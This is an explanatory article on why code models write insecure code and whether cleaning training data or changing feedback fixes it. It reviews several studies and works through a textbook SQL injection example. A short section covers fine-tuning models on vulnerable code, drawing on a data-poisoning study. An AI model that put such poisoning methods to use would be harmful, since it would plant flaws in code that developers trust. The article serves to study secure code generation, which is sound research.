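# Training code models to write secure code: cleaning the training data and changing the feedback

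## Why code models write insecure code, and where training could change it

A code model is a language model that writes programs, either by completing code a programmer has started or by answering a request in plain English. Code models learn mostly from public code, much of which has security flaws. The companies that build these models then train them further on feedback that mostly rewards programs that work. As a result, the models often write insecure code even when nobody asks for it. Researchers have discussed two remedies since 2021: cleaning the code that models learn from, and changing the feedback so that a secure program scores higher than one that merely runs.

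### One function, written twice

Take a website that has to look up a user by name. Most databases accept commands in a language called SQL, and a Python program could send the command in either of these ways:

```python
def find_user_pasted(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'").fetchall()

def find_user_parameterised(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchall()
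```

The pasted version inserts the name into the text of the command. The parameterised version sends the command with a placeholder (the question mark) and sends the name separately, so the database treats the value only as a name, whatever it contains.

An ordinary test puts a user called alice into the database, asks for alice, and checks that her record comes back. Both versions pass. Now a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the name box. The pasted version sends this:

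```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark in the visitor's input ends the name early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since 'a' equals 'a' in every row, the database returns every user. The parameterised version treats the whole input as a name and finds no match.

This attack is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard reference entry on it, describes an attack of the same form and a more damaging one that ends the first command and adds a second to delete the whole table, which works only if the database accepts several commands at once. According to the entry, a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers in 2008 and worked against many different programs. The fix is old and has no drawback here. Even a tester who isn't thinking about attackers can find the flaw by trying a name like O'Reilly, because the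 apostrophe makes the pasted version crash, but testing only with alice won't reveal it.

### The vocabulary

The pasted version has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not. Security specialists classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered weakness types that the MITRE Corporation maintains. SQL injection is CWE-89. The catalogue is a tree, with broad entries such as CWE-20 (improper input validation) above narrower ones. Whether anyone can exploit a weakness in a given program also depends on what surrounds the code. If `name` always came from a fixed list inside the program, the pasted version would still be bad practice, but no outsider could exploit it.

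There are two main ways to check for such flaws automatically. A static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Bandit, for instance, can warn when a program builds SQL by joining strings. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, builds a graph of the program and can trace data from its source to where it ends up. An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. In this example, it would call each function with the visitor's odd input and check whether the function returns other people's records.

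Functional correctness means that the code does what the request asked for, and researchers usually measure it with tests like the alice one. Code can be functionally correct without being secure, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a lookup function that always returns an empty list is safe from injection but useless. Careful studies therefore report a functional-and-secure rate, the share of programs that pass both the functional tests and the security tests. This rate can't be calculated from the two separate scores. If 80 programs in 100 work and 60 in 100 resist attack, the share that does both could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent.

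### How training favours one version or the other

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token (a word or part of one) in a huge corpus of text and code by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable, by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.

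Security does not appear in that formula. Suppose that, in the places where public code looks up a user, a share *q* of the examples paste the name and the others use a parameter. If the model pastes with probability *p*, its average loss at this fork is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. In other words, the model that fits its corpus best pastes exactly as often as its corpus does. Real models are less tidy, because they also react to the code around the gap, but the pull is towards the common version, whatever its merits.

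Most of the training corpus comes from open-source repositories, which largely do not enforce secure coding. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two corpora. The Stack's first version holds 6 terabytes of source code in 358 programming languages, and The Pile includes 95 gigabytes of GitHub data and 32 gigabytes from question-and-answer forums. Model developers often do not disclose what went into a corpus or whether anyone cleaned it. Code that models write today also ends up in public repositories, and later models learn from it.

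Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually with the same objective as before, so the model learns to write code more like the new examples. If those examples use parameterised queries, the model becomes more likely to use them too. Examples selected only because they pass tests can contain either parameterised or insecure queries, and fine-tuning on them may well make the insecure version more likely.

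The last stage of training uses feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score new answers. The code model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the code model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. For code, developers can also use tests to produce the score instead of human comparisons.

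Both lookup functions pass a test for alice. A person who runs both sees the same record twice, and will probably choose the more readable version unless they know about SQL injection. Neither kind of feedback then rewards security, so the habit from pretraining tends to survive. Feedback starts to favour the parameterised version only when the scoring includes an attack, an analyser or a knowledgeable reader.

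### The first evidence

OpenAI's Codex was a version of the language model GPT-3 fine-tuned on code from GitHub, and its descendants powered the first GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, warned that the model could pick up "bad habits" from its training data. OpenAI's researchers tested this by asking models of several sizes to create encryption keys and settings. They collected about 30,000 samples and counted only clear errors: RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits, or the AES cipher in ECB mode, which experts reject. The models made these errors frequently. The researchers saw no robust trend across a roughly tenfold range of model sizes, which suggests that scale alone would not fix the problem.

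A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of the mechanism. The researchers placed three solved problems before a new task, with solutions that were either correct or subtly buggy. After buggy examples, the models wrote worse code than they were capable of, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. These were ordinary bugs, not security holes, but the formula above predicts this behaviour because the training objective rewards a good match to what came before.

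The first systematic study of security, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, followed within weeks. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a particular weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 usable programs that resulted were vulnerable. In the main set of 1,084 programs, which covered 18 of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, 50 per cent of the C programs and 38 per cent of the Python programs were vulnerable.

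The well-known 40 per cent rate comes from situations chosen because they invite mistakes, so it is a poor measure of how often Copilot went wrong in everyday work. It may also understate how often the code in those situations was insecure, because Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the one weakness its scenario targeted and gave incomplete code the benefit of the doubt. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit the weakness or whether the program worked. If the task was to delete a record and Copilot updated it instead, the security verdict stayed the same, so the study has no functional-and-secure rate. A 2023 replication, summarised in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), found about 27 per cent. Neither rate covers models released since then.

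A smaller part of the study matters more for training than the headline result. Pearce and colleagues took one SQL task, removing an email address from a database, and varied the text around it.

| Change to the prompt | Usable programs | Open to SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 6 |
| A secure SQL function added above the gap | 18 | 0 |
| A vulnerable SQL function added above the gap | 18 | 17 |
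| Comment begins "in a secure manner" | 25 | 10 |
| Comment added: "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 25 | 12 |

The samples are small, so the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0 of 18 and 17 of 18 could not. Copilot could write both versions. Which one it wrote depended on the neighbouring code, and asking for security in words did not help.

They also observed that what counts as secure code changes over time. Copilot often protected passwords with MD5, a method that programmers once considered safe but no longer do. A lot of old code still uses MD5, and Copilot repeated it. Such code may have been good practice when it was written, which makes it hard to sort a corpus into secure and insecure code permanently.

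SQL injection (CWE-89) is also an unusually easy case. Jahromi and colleagues tried one fine-tuning method and three prompting methods on five newer models, and all four removed it every time. Improper input validation was much harder, and some repairs introduced new weaknesses of that type. There is one well-known right way to write an SQL query, whereas proper validation depends on what the program is for.

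### Two proposals, and who makes them

The Codex paper suggests both remedies in an appendix. For the data, it suggests removing buggy or insecure code from the pretraining corpus, keeping all the code but labeling it by quality and asking for the "high quality" label when the model is in use, or fine-tuning only on good code. For the feedback, it suggests RLHF, with people judging whether the generated code is correct and helpful, assisted by automated tests and formal verification tools (programs that try to prove properties of code).

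Later work mostly develops either data cleaning or feedback. Xia (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, argues for strict cleaning that keeps only code without detectable vulnerabilities. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey, calls for both cleaner data and a changed learning signal as early as pretraining, arguing that later corrections face "an uphill battle" against habits the model has already absorbed. In practice, much of the effort has gone into the later stages. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes a progression from fine-tuning on curated security fixes, to synthetic examples, to reinforcement learning with security in the reward.

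Ji and colleagues, who research policy, argue that the way models are ranked may make security a lower priority during training. When they wrote, the usual benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests. Leaderboards based on such scores affect which models people download, but the scores don't measure security, so a developer who teaches a model to write parameterised queries gains no points for it.

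This account of the incentives is convincing, but there is less direct evidence that they have made models less secure. Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Meta in which models with better coding ability produced insecure code more often. Their own test gave mixed results. They gave five models 67 requests for C programs and ran the output through ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that break a program's safety properties. On average, ESBMC found a bug in 48 per cent of the programs, and about 30 per cent passed. The two largest models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had the most programs that passed, but GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the more capable GPT-4. The prompts came from a set designed to provoke errors, and Ji and colleagues treat their numbers as a rough upper bound.

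Ji and colleagues ask model developers to remove known vulnerable code from training datasets, assess models on security benchmarks as well as functional ones, and keep monitoring for unforeseen insecure output. They also want leaderboards to rank models on security. Removing vulnerable code is almost exactly the first remedy, cleaning the training data. The requests about benchmarks don't specify a training method, but developers optimise for benchmark results, so measuring security would give them a reason to adopt the second remedy, changing the feedback. Ji and colleagues address developers because checking currently falls mainly on users, and small firms and individuals are the least able to do it.

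Heads of agencies have since made the same demand. On 24 March 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the RSA security conference that developers have to build and train AI coding tools "from the outset" to avoid creating vulnerabilities or passing on old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. The centre's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, asked on the same day for models that produce safe code by default. Neither specified how to train such a model, and the centre admitted that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" in a blog post quoted in The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

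Other advice from 2026 does not call for changes to training. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure by design?*, agree that developers do not curate training code for security. They show a file-upload function from ChatGPT that works correctly but lets a visitor overwrite other files or upload a malicious program. However, their recommendations are for programmers, organisations and teachers. This advice is prudent for anyone who has to ship software this year, but it leaves the user to catch every flaw the model produces.

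### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The results above are consistent with insecure training data causing insecure output, as most people in the field assume, but they do not establish it. Pearce and colleagues could not see Copilot's training data, and their SQL experiment changed the prompt, which gives only indirect evidence about the corpus. A model might also write the pasted version for reasons that cleaning the data would not change, such as a short request that doesn't show that strangers will supply the name. The direct test is to train the same model twice, once on the original data and once on a cleaned copy, and compare how secure the output is and how often it works. Checking how often it works matters because a filter also removes code from which the model might have learned something useful.

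Later feedback may be able to correct the habit for SQL injection. Copilot wrote the secure version every time when the context suggested it, so feedback would only have to make an answer the model already produces more likely. Feedback looks less promising in other scenarios. When Pearce and colleagues asked for C code to list a directory that the user names, all 21 completions were vulnerable, and so were all 7 completions of a Python task to unpack an archive safely. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already produces some of the time. If a secure answer almost never appears, the reward will have little effect unless someone supplies examples of secure code first.

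Both remedies require judging whether code is secure, once for every function in a corpus or every answer in a training run. The Codex paper suggested filtering with formal analysis because most people find it very hard to write bug-free code. But tools cannot judge every weakness. Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL where they could and marked the rest by hand, because CodeQL had trouble with the sizes of memory buffers and could not determine what makes an uploaded file "dangerous". They left out 7 of MITRE's top 25 weaknesses, mostly because CodeQL could not detect them or because a verdict would have needed far more context than a single file. One of the seven was missing authorisation, where a program never checks whether a user may do what they are asking to do. A filter or reward that relies on the same kind of tool will treat such a program as secure.

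## Removing flagged functions before fine-tuning: two experiments

Researchers have rarely tested data cleaning directly, by training one copy of a model on the original data and another on the cleaned data. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, and found only ten that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. Most of the ten audited a corpus, compared outputs or planted bad examples. Two experiments from 2025 come closer to a direct test, although both clean only the data used to fine-tune models that were already pretrained.

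### 4.4 million functions, with and without the flagged ones

For *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) started with about 24 million Python files in The Stack. They extracted every function that had a written description, tidied the descriptions, and dropped tests, placeholders and very long functions. This left 5,516,412 pairs of description and function. They used 80 per cent of the pairs for training and 10 per cent for testing.

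They then ran the static analyser Semgrep on the 4,413,130 training functions, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98 per cent), and another 37,253 had syntax errors.

More than half of the problems in the flagged functions were lapses in good practice, most often opening a file without specifying its text encoding. Only 20 per cent of the flagged functions had a security problem, about 44,000 functions or 1 per cent of the training set. The most common security problem was deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502), where a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have written. SQL injection was also in the top five.

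Improta and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. They trained one on the full training set and the other on the 4,156,154 functions left after removing everything flagged or syntactically broken. Both copies had the same settings and went through their data once. Each then wrote a function for each of the 551,641 pairs of descriptions and signatures in the test set, and the researchers checked the results with Semgrep.

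Semgrep flagged 5.85 per cent of the functions written by the model trained on the full data and 2.16 per cent of those written by the model trained on the cleaned data. Syntax errors fell slightly, from 7.13 to 6.68 per cent. On HumanEval, the full-data model solved 51 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and the cleaned-data model 50 per cent, a difference of one or two problems out of 164. A real loss of a few points could go undetected on a benchmark that small. But on the large test set, both models reproduced the original programmer's function exactly in 11 per cent of cases, so there is no sign that cleaning did much harm.

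The cleaned set was about 6 per cent smaller, and Improta and colleagues did not train a third copy with the same number of functions removed at random. They also trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Still, it's hard to see how either gap in the design could explain a 63 per cent fall in flagged functions. The training data clearly affected whether the model picked up the patterns that Semgrep looks for.

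### How much of the fall was in security

That 63 per cent covers all kinds of problem. For security, the paper gives the total number of findings for each model and the percentage that concern security, which is enough to work out the counts:

- Trained on everything: 6.87% of 73,251 ≈ 5,032 security findings
- Trained on the cleaned set: 12.29% of 22,466 ≈ 2,761 security findings
- Reduction: (5,032 − 2,761) / 5,032 ≈ 45%

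The total number of findings fell by 69 per cent. The same calculation for the other main categories, and for DeepSeek-Coder before any of this fine-tuning, gives:

| Kind of finding | Before fine-tuning | Trained on everything | Trained on the cleaned set | Change from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,833 | 47,884 | 13,765 | −71% |
| Best practice | 28,579 | 18,386 | 4,623 | −75% |
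| Security | 5,149 | 5,032 | 2,761 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,123 | 1,875 | 1,283 | −32% |
| All findings | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Maintainability findings account for two thirds of the total fall. Many of them concerned code that mentioned a method without calling it, which has little to do with security. Security findings fell from about 9 to 5 per thousand functions written, a worthwhile reduction but much less impressive than the headline figure. Improta and colleagues tested whether the overall fall in flagged functions was statistically significant, but did not report a separate test for security.

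Fine-tuning on the uncleaned data left the number of security findings almost unchanged from before fine-tuning, at about 5,000. The improvement therefore seems to come from the cleaning rather than from fine-tuning itself.

About 2,800 security findings remained even though the second model's fine-tuning data contained no function that Semgrep had flagged. Pretraining is a likely cause, because DeepSeek-Coder had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the fine-tuning set held at most 4.5 billion (4.4 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens each), or less than 0.3 per cent as many. Some of the requests may also have called for code that Semgrep flags, since the descriptions came from real projects. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations.

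Not every security finding is a vulnerability, either. The paper's showcase example is a function that "creates an hashed column using the listing id for the vehicle". The model trained on all the data used MD5, the old hashing method that Copilot often chose for passwords, while the model trained on the cleaned data used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep flagged the MD5 version because MD5 is unsuitable for cryptographic signatures. But this function only turns the ID of a vehicle listing into a label, and nothing in the request suggests that an attacker would gain from breaking it. SHA-256 is the better default, so it's useful for a model to learn to prefer it, but it's not clear that this change made any program safer.

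### Five prompts

Xia and her co-author Manar Alalfi ran a much smaller version of the experiment in November 2025. They took 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of commented functions from GitHub, and checked each one with Bandit, which flagged 6,965 (6.1 per cent), below the 10 to 15 per cent they expected. They then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, an older and smaller code model, for five passes each. One copy was trained on all the functions and the other on the 106,846 that Bandit did not flag.

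Bandit flagged 6 per cent of functions, about six times the share in which Semgrep found a security problem, though both studies used Python from GitHub. The studies examined different functions and also defined security problems differently. Xia and Alalfi list web requests without a time limit as vulnerabilities, whereas Semgrep classed them as a best-practice issue. What "cleaned" means for a dataset, and what the 45 per cent above means, depend on such definitions.

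They tested the two models on five requests that invite insecure code, and judged the answers by hand as well as with Bandit.

| Request | Trained on everything | Trained on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Broken, security not rated | Broken, security not rated |
| Check whether a user exists in an SQL database | Fixable, insecure | Fixable, secure |
| Run a shell command | Broken, security not rated | Broken, security not rated |
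| Evaluate an expression | Broken, security not rated | Broken, security not rated |
| Load data from a file | Correct, secure | Correct, secure |

When asked to run a shell command, both models gave broken answers that repeated the same pair of lines dozens of times and never ran anything. One of the two answers rated correct also looks doubtful, because the full-data model's function for loading a file puts the contents in one variable and returns another.

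So the comparison depends on the SQL request. The full-data model pasted the username into the query. The cleaned-data model used a placeholder, but it repeated the condition `username = ?` over and over and never formed a valid query. Xia and Alalfi show how to repair that line. The repaired function is safe from injection but useless, because it still returns `True` whenever the query runs without an error, whether or not it finds a user.

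Each model answered each request three times, but the repeated answers were identical, so this is one observation per model. If each model had an even chance of pasting or using a placeholder, whatever its training data, this result would occur one time in four. The cleaned-data model also had a slightly lower training loss, but the losses come from different datasets, so the gap is weak evidence about quality.

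Xia and Alalfi call their evidence "weak but supporting", and even that seems generous. They also conclude that cleaning does not make code less correct, but both models fail most of the requests, so there is very little correctness to lose. The experiment is best read as a trial run of a method that needs a stronger model and hundreds of requests.

### When one tool both filters and grades

Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from Improta and colleagues, and their experiment has a more basic problem. They used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove from the training data and to measure whether the output had improved.

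A simple rule might flag SQL only when a program joins strings inside the call to the database. Filtering with this rule removes functions that do this but keeps those that build the same unsafe query a few lines earlier and pass it in a variable. The filtered training data therefore contains fewer examples of the first form and just as many of the second. When the same rule checks the trained model's output, the score improves even if the model now writes the second form wherever it used to write the first.

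The size of the error depends on how much insecure code the tool can detect. If it can detect a share *r* of the insecure code a model writes, and filtering cuts that part by 45 per cent and leaves the rest unchanged, then insecure code as a whole falls by only 45 × *r* per cent, or about 23 per cent when *r* is half. The share can be far lower than half. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports one benchmark where Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6 per cent of the working but insecure programs. Filtering might also reduce the insecure code that the tool misses, if training on tidier code makes the model write more carefully in general, but Semgrep cannot show whether this happens.

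Improta and colleagues checked Semgrep by hand. Two of them inspected 400 randomly chosen findings and judged 97.75 per cent to be real. This suggests that Semgrep raised few false alarms, but the check did not measure how many flaws it missed. Most findings had nothing to do with security, so the check is also weaker evidence about the security rules than the sample size suggests.

The best evidence on how much the choice of grader matters comes from Lunghi and colleagues, though they worked with finished models and left the training data alone. They tested four ways of giving a model an analyser's warnings so that it could rewrite the flagged code. They tried each on three models, for 12 comparisons in total. The benchmark favoured the analysers, because its creators had chosen tasks whose solutions analysers tend to flag. In all 12 comparisons, the share of programs that worked and drew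 no warning from Semgrep or Bandit rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. Lunghi and colleagues also used a language model as a separate judge, after comparing it with two human engineers. By its judgements, the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only 2 of the 12 comparisons.

With Qwen2.5-72B, one method raised the share of working programs without warnings from 19 to 44 per cent, but the share that worked and were secure, according to the judge, fell from 35 to 31 per cent. Many of the warnings had been false alarms, so clearing them did not make the programs more secure, and some of the rewrites broke the program.

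Filtering a dataset is a milder intervention than asking a model to pass an analyser's checks, so the gap may be smaller in the study by Improta and colleagues. But they ran no independent security check to measure it.

Adding a second analyser is the easiest improvement. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which compares methods of making existing models write safer code, relies mainly on CodeQL but adds a benchmark that also uses a second analyser, SonarQube. The researchers also inspected 40 outputs by hand. These checks make it less likely that the result is a quirk of one tool, but two analysers can miss the same flaws. Lunghi and colleagues point out that Semgrep and Bandit have rules for many of the same patterns, so their results tend to agree. Exploit tests would be more convincing, because an attack works or fails regardless of how the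 programmer arranged the code. Neither of the 2025 cleaning experiments used them. Improta and colleagues also measured correctness and security on different sets of programs, so their results don't give a functional-and-secure rate.

The same problem affects a commercial claim. In October 2025 Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, launched a service that repairs or removes flawed code in training datasets. *Announcing SonarSweep* (Sonar, 2025), by its chief executive, Tariq Shaukat, reports that models fine-tuned on the treated data wrote code with up to 67 per cent fewer vulnerabilities on 4,442 Java assignments, with no loss of functional correctness. Sonar's engine cleaned the data and Sonar's own analysis counted the vulnerabilities. The 67 per cent figure is also the best result among several models, and the announcement does not give the others, so it is weak evidence that cleaning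 the data makes generated code more secure.

### Adding flawed code instead of removing it

If flawed examples cause flawed output, adding more of them should make a model worse. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, with fewer than 700 training functions, in which the rate of vulnerable output grew faster than the share of vulnerable examples.

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) got a less clear result from a larger test, a control experiment in *Poison with Style* that used ordinary vulnerable code from public repositories. They scanned 6 million scripts from The Stack with CodeQL and fine-tuned the model on the flagged ones, training it to fill in the vulnerable function from the rest of the script. They then used CodeQL to check how often the original and fine-tuned versions wrote code with each weakness.

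| Weakness | Original model | After fine-tuning on vulnerable public code |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | Not reported |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3.2% | Not reported |

Tran and colleagues conclude that vulnerable public code does not significantly raise the rate of some dangerous weaknesses, and they name cross-site scripting (where a page runs a script that an attacker has supplied), command injection and SQL injection. Their numbers support this only for cross-site scripting, which stayed rare but still became more than four times as common. They found too few examples of command injection to fine-tune for it, and they give no figure for SQL injection. Improper input validation rose elevenfold. On balance, the experiment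 supports the idea that models copy flaws from their fine-tuning data, although CodeQL again both selected the data and graded the results.

Their explanation for the weak results is plausible. Public code contains few examples of some weaknesses, and those examples come from programs that do very different things, so the model has little chance to learn a common pattern. By the same reasoning, if adding a handful of scattered examples barely makes a weakness more common in the model's code, removing a similar handful from a fine-tuning set probably won't make it much rarer.

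Fine-tuning can also make a model's code less secure when the new data contains no flawed code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that fine-tuning on text that wasn't code raised vulnerabilities in generated code by an average of 27.3 per cent in Llama models and 9.5 per cent in Qwen models, even when the code still worked. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can therefore mislead, because the fine-tuning itself may change how securely the model writes code. Improta and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing two fine-tuned copies.

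No fine-tuning experiment can show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on the flawed code. DeepSeek-Coder's developers have not released its pretraining data, so Improta and colleagues could not check how many insecure functions the model had already learned from. Their result shows that a fairly small amount of filtered code late in training can weaken some insecure habits. Cleaning the pretraining corpus might prevent more of those habits from forming, but it would require the same judgements about far more code.

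## Cleaning a whole pretraining corpus: delete, repair or label

The second version of The Stack, the public code corpus, contains code in more than 600 programming languages, more than any team could read. Anyone who wants to clean it needs an efficient way to find the flawed files, and then has to choose between deleting them, replacing them with repaired versions, and keeping them but labeling them as flawed.

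### Finding flaws that somebody has already fixed

Most programmers keep their projects in Git, a program that stores the past versions of every file. Each change, called a commit, has a short message from the programmer, such as "fix SQL injection in login". Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, used these histories to find files in The Stack v2 that somebody later corrected. Their method has five steps:

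1. Git calculates a fingerprint for each version of a file from its contents. The Stack v2 includes these fingerprints, so the researchers did not have to analyse any code.
2. They looked up the fingerprints in World of Code, a research collection that covers nearly all public repositories. It holds about 26 billion file versions, almost 45 times as many as The Stack v2.
3. World of Code compares each project before and after a commit and records which new version of a file replaced which old one. If any project replaced a version that is in The Stack v2, that version is out of date.
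4. They searched the commit message for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error". If they found one, they counted the old version as buggy.
5. They also searched the message for a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list of individual vulnerabilities in particular products, whereas CWE lists types of weakness. If they found a number, they counted the old version as vulnerable.

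They did this for the full corpus and for a smaller version that its makers had filtered and stripped of near-duplicates. Most of the percentages below come from samples of 1 in 128. The approximate file counts come from multiplying the percentages.

| | Full corpus | Smaller, filtered version |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 582,933,549 | 87,175,702 |
| Never changed after creation | 58% | 53% |
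| Out of date | 17.3% (about 101 million) | 10.2% (about 9 million) |
| Buggy, as a share of the out-of-date files | 17.3% (about 17 million) | 14.4% (about 1.3 million) |
| Known to be vulnerable, as a share of the buggy files | 2.4% (about 400,000) | 19,944 files, from a complete count |

Known-vulnerable files make up about 7 in 10,000 files in the full corpus and 2 in 10,000 in the smaller one. The 2.4 per cent is not a share of the whole corpus.

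Of the figures in the last two rows, only 19,944 is a complete count. The others are rough because they come from a sample of commits that is more likely to include files that many projects copied and changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus write that the counts in this sample can be multiplied by 128, but that would give 649 million out-of-date files in a corpus of 583 million files.

The labels are rough too. The researchers read 20 of the "fix" commits and found 3 that were not clearly bug fixes, but with so small a sample the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 per cent. They also treat every file that a commit changed as flawed. In the full corpus, the 845 sampled commits that mention a CVE changed 20,765 files, about 25 each, and probably not all of those files had a vulnerability.

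### What a later version can and cannot replace

A later version of a file makes a good replacement because it is usually the same program with a correction. If a project once pasted a visitor's name into its SQL and now uses a placeholder, swapping in the later file removes the unsafe query and keeps the code around it. Someone who worked on the project wrote the correction, so no tool has to generate one. The median commit that updated a file dates from June 2020, so many of these corrections were about four years old or older when The Stack v2 was released.

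A newer version can contain new bugs. It may also be out of date, and then the search has to continue to the next version. Jahanshahi and Mockus argue that most fixes do more good than harm, which seems right.

Flaws that nobody has fixed are the bigger problem. More than half of the files have never changed, so there is no later version to reveal a flaw, and an abandoned student project with a login page open to injection attacks would count as clean. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect, without direct evidence, that many of these files got little use. If so, users and attackers were also least likely to expose flaws in them.

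The method also misses fixes with uninformative commit messages, such as "update query". It handles exact copies well, because a fix in one project identifies the same old file everywhere else. But changing a single character changes the file's fingerprint, so the method misses a vulnerable function pasted into a different file.

These gaps probably explain why the method finds so few vulnerable files. In the fine-tuning experiment by Improta and colleagues, Semgrep found a security problem in about 1 per cent of Python functions, roughly 40 times the share of known-vulnerable files in the smaller corpus. This comparison is rough, because files and functions are different units and many of Semgrep's findings are not exploitable. But replacing 20,000 files out of 87 million would barely change how often most insecure patterns appear in the training data. Version histories provide reliable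 repairs with little effort, but they can't clean a corpus on their own.

### Whether flaws in the corpus reach the output

No public experiment appears to have pretrained the same code model with and without insecure code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* traces insecure output to the pretraining data, but *Cracks in The Stack* acknowledges that direct evidence for such a link is "currently lacking". The closest tests, by Improta and colleagues and by Xia and Alalfi, cleaned only fine-tuning data.

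In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence. They took 16,899 ordinary one-line bugs from Java projects, each with its fix, and checked whether the buggy or the fixed version appeared in The Stack v2. They then gave the code before each line to several models trained on this corpus and collected five completions. The bugs were not selected for relevance to security.

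The models reproduced the buggy line much more often than the fixed one. They did so most often when the corpus contained only the buggy version, and least often when it contained neither. Having only the fixed version in the corpus helped just slightly. StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved similarly.

This fits the idea that models copy flaws from pretraining, but the researchers did not test it by changing the corpus. The bugs that appeared without their fixes also survived unusually long, for an average of 14,152 commits against 6,169 for the whole set. A bug that programmers overlook for years may look natural, and a model might write it without having seen it. The models preferred the buggy line even when the corpus contained neither version. Cleaning would therefore probably reduce such bugs without eliminating them.

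### A hundred functions, treated three ways

Suppose a corpus contains 100 functions that look up a user, of which 30 paste the name into the query. An analyser catches 15 of the 30 and raises no false alarms. If a model reproduces the mix it learned from, as the pretraining formula predicts, the three treatments have these results:

| Treatment | What the model learns from | Pasted queries in its output |
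|---|---|---|
| None | 100 functions, 30 of them pasted | 30% |
| Delete the flagged functions | 85 functions, 15 of them pasted | 17.6% |
| Repair the flagged functions | 100 functions, 15 of them pasted | 15% |
| Label the flagged functions | 85 labelled good, 15 of them pasted, and 15 labelled bad | 17.6% when the prompt includes the "good" label |

The results are close because the 15 pasted queries the analyser missed stay in the data under every treatment. A better analyser would matter more than the choice between deletion, repair and labelling. That choice mainly affects what else the model learns.

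Deletion is the simplest option, but it can remove a lot of good code. Models usually pretrain on whole files. If each function independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw, about 18 per cent of files with 20 functions have at least one flawed function (1 − 0.99^20). A filter that deletes whole files would remove all of these, even though most of their code is sound. Real flaws tend to cluster, so the loss would be smaller. A filter could instead remove only the flawed function, but the rest of the file might then call a function that no longer exists.

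Repair keeps the surrounding code but needs a correct fix for each flaw. SonarSweep, a commercial service from Sonar, repairs or removes flawed code. Sonar's chief executive, Shaukat, says it can fix more than 6,700 types of issue across more than 35 programming languages. Besides the reduction in vulnerabilities, he reports up to 42 per cent fewer bugs. Sonar also offers the service for pretraining, but both reductions are its own best results from models that it only fine-tuned on the treated data, so they don't show what repairing a pretraining corpus would achieve.

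A language model could also do the rewriting. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes pretraining in which a stronger, already trained model rewrites text for the new model to learn from. This improved the factuality, safety and quality of what the new model wrote, but was slower than ordinary pretraining. The researchers did not apply it to vulnerabilities in code, where a rewrite could also break a program.

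### Labels during pretraining

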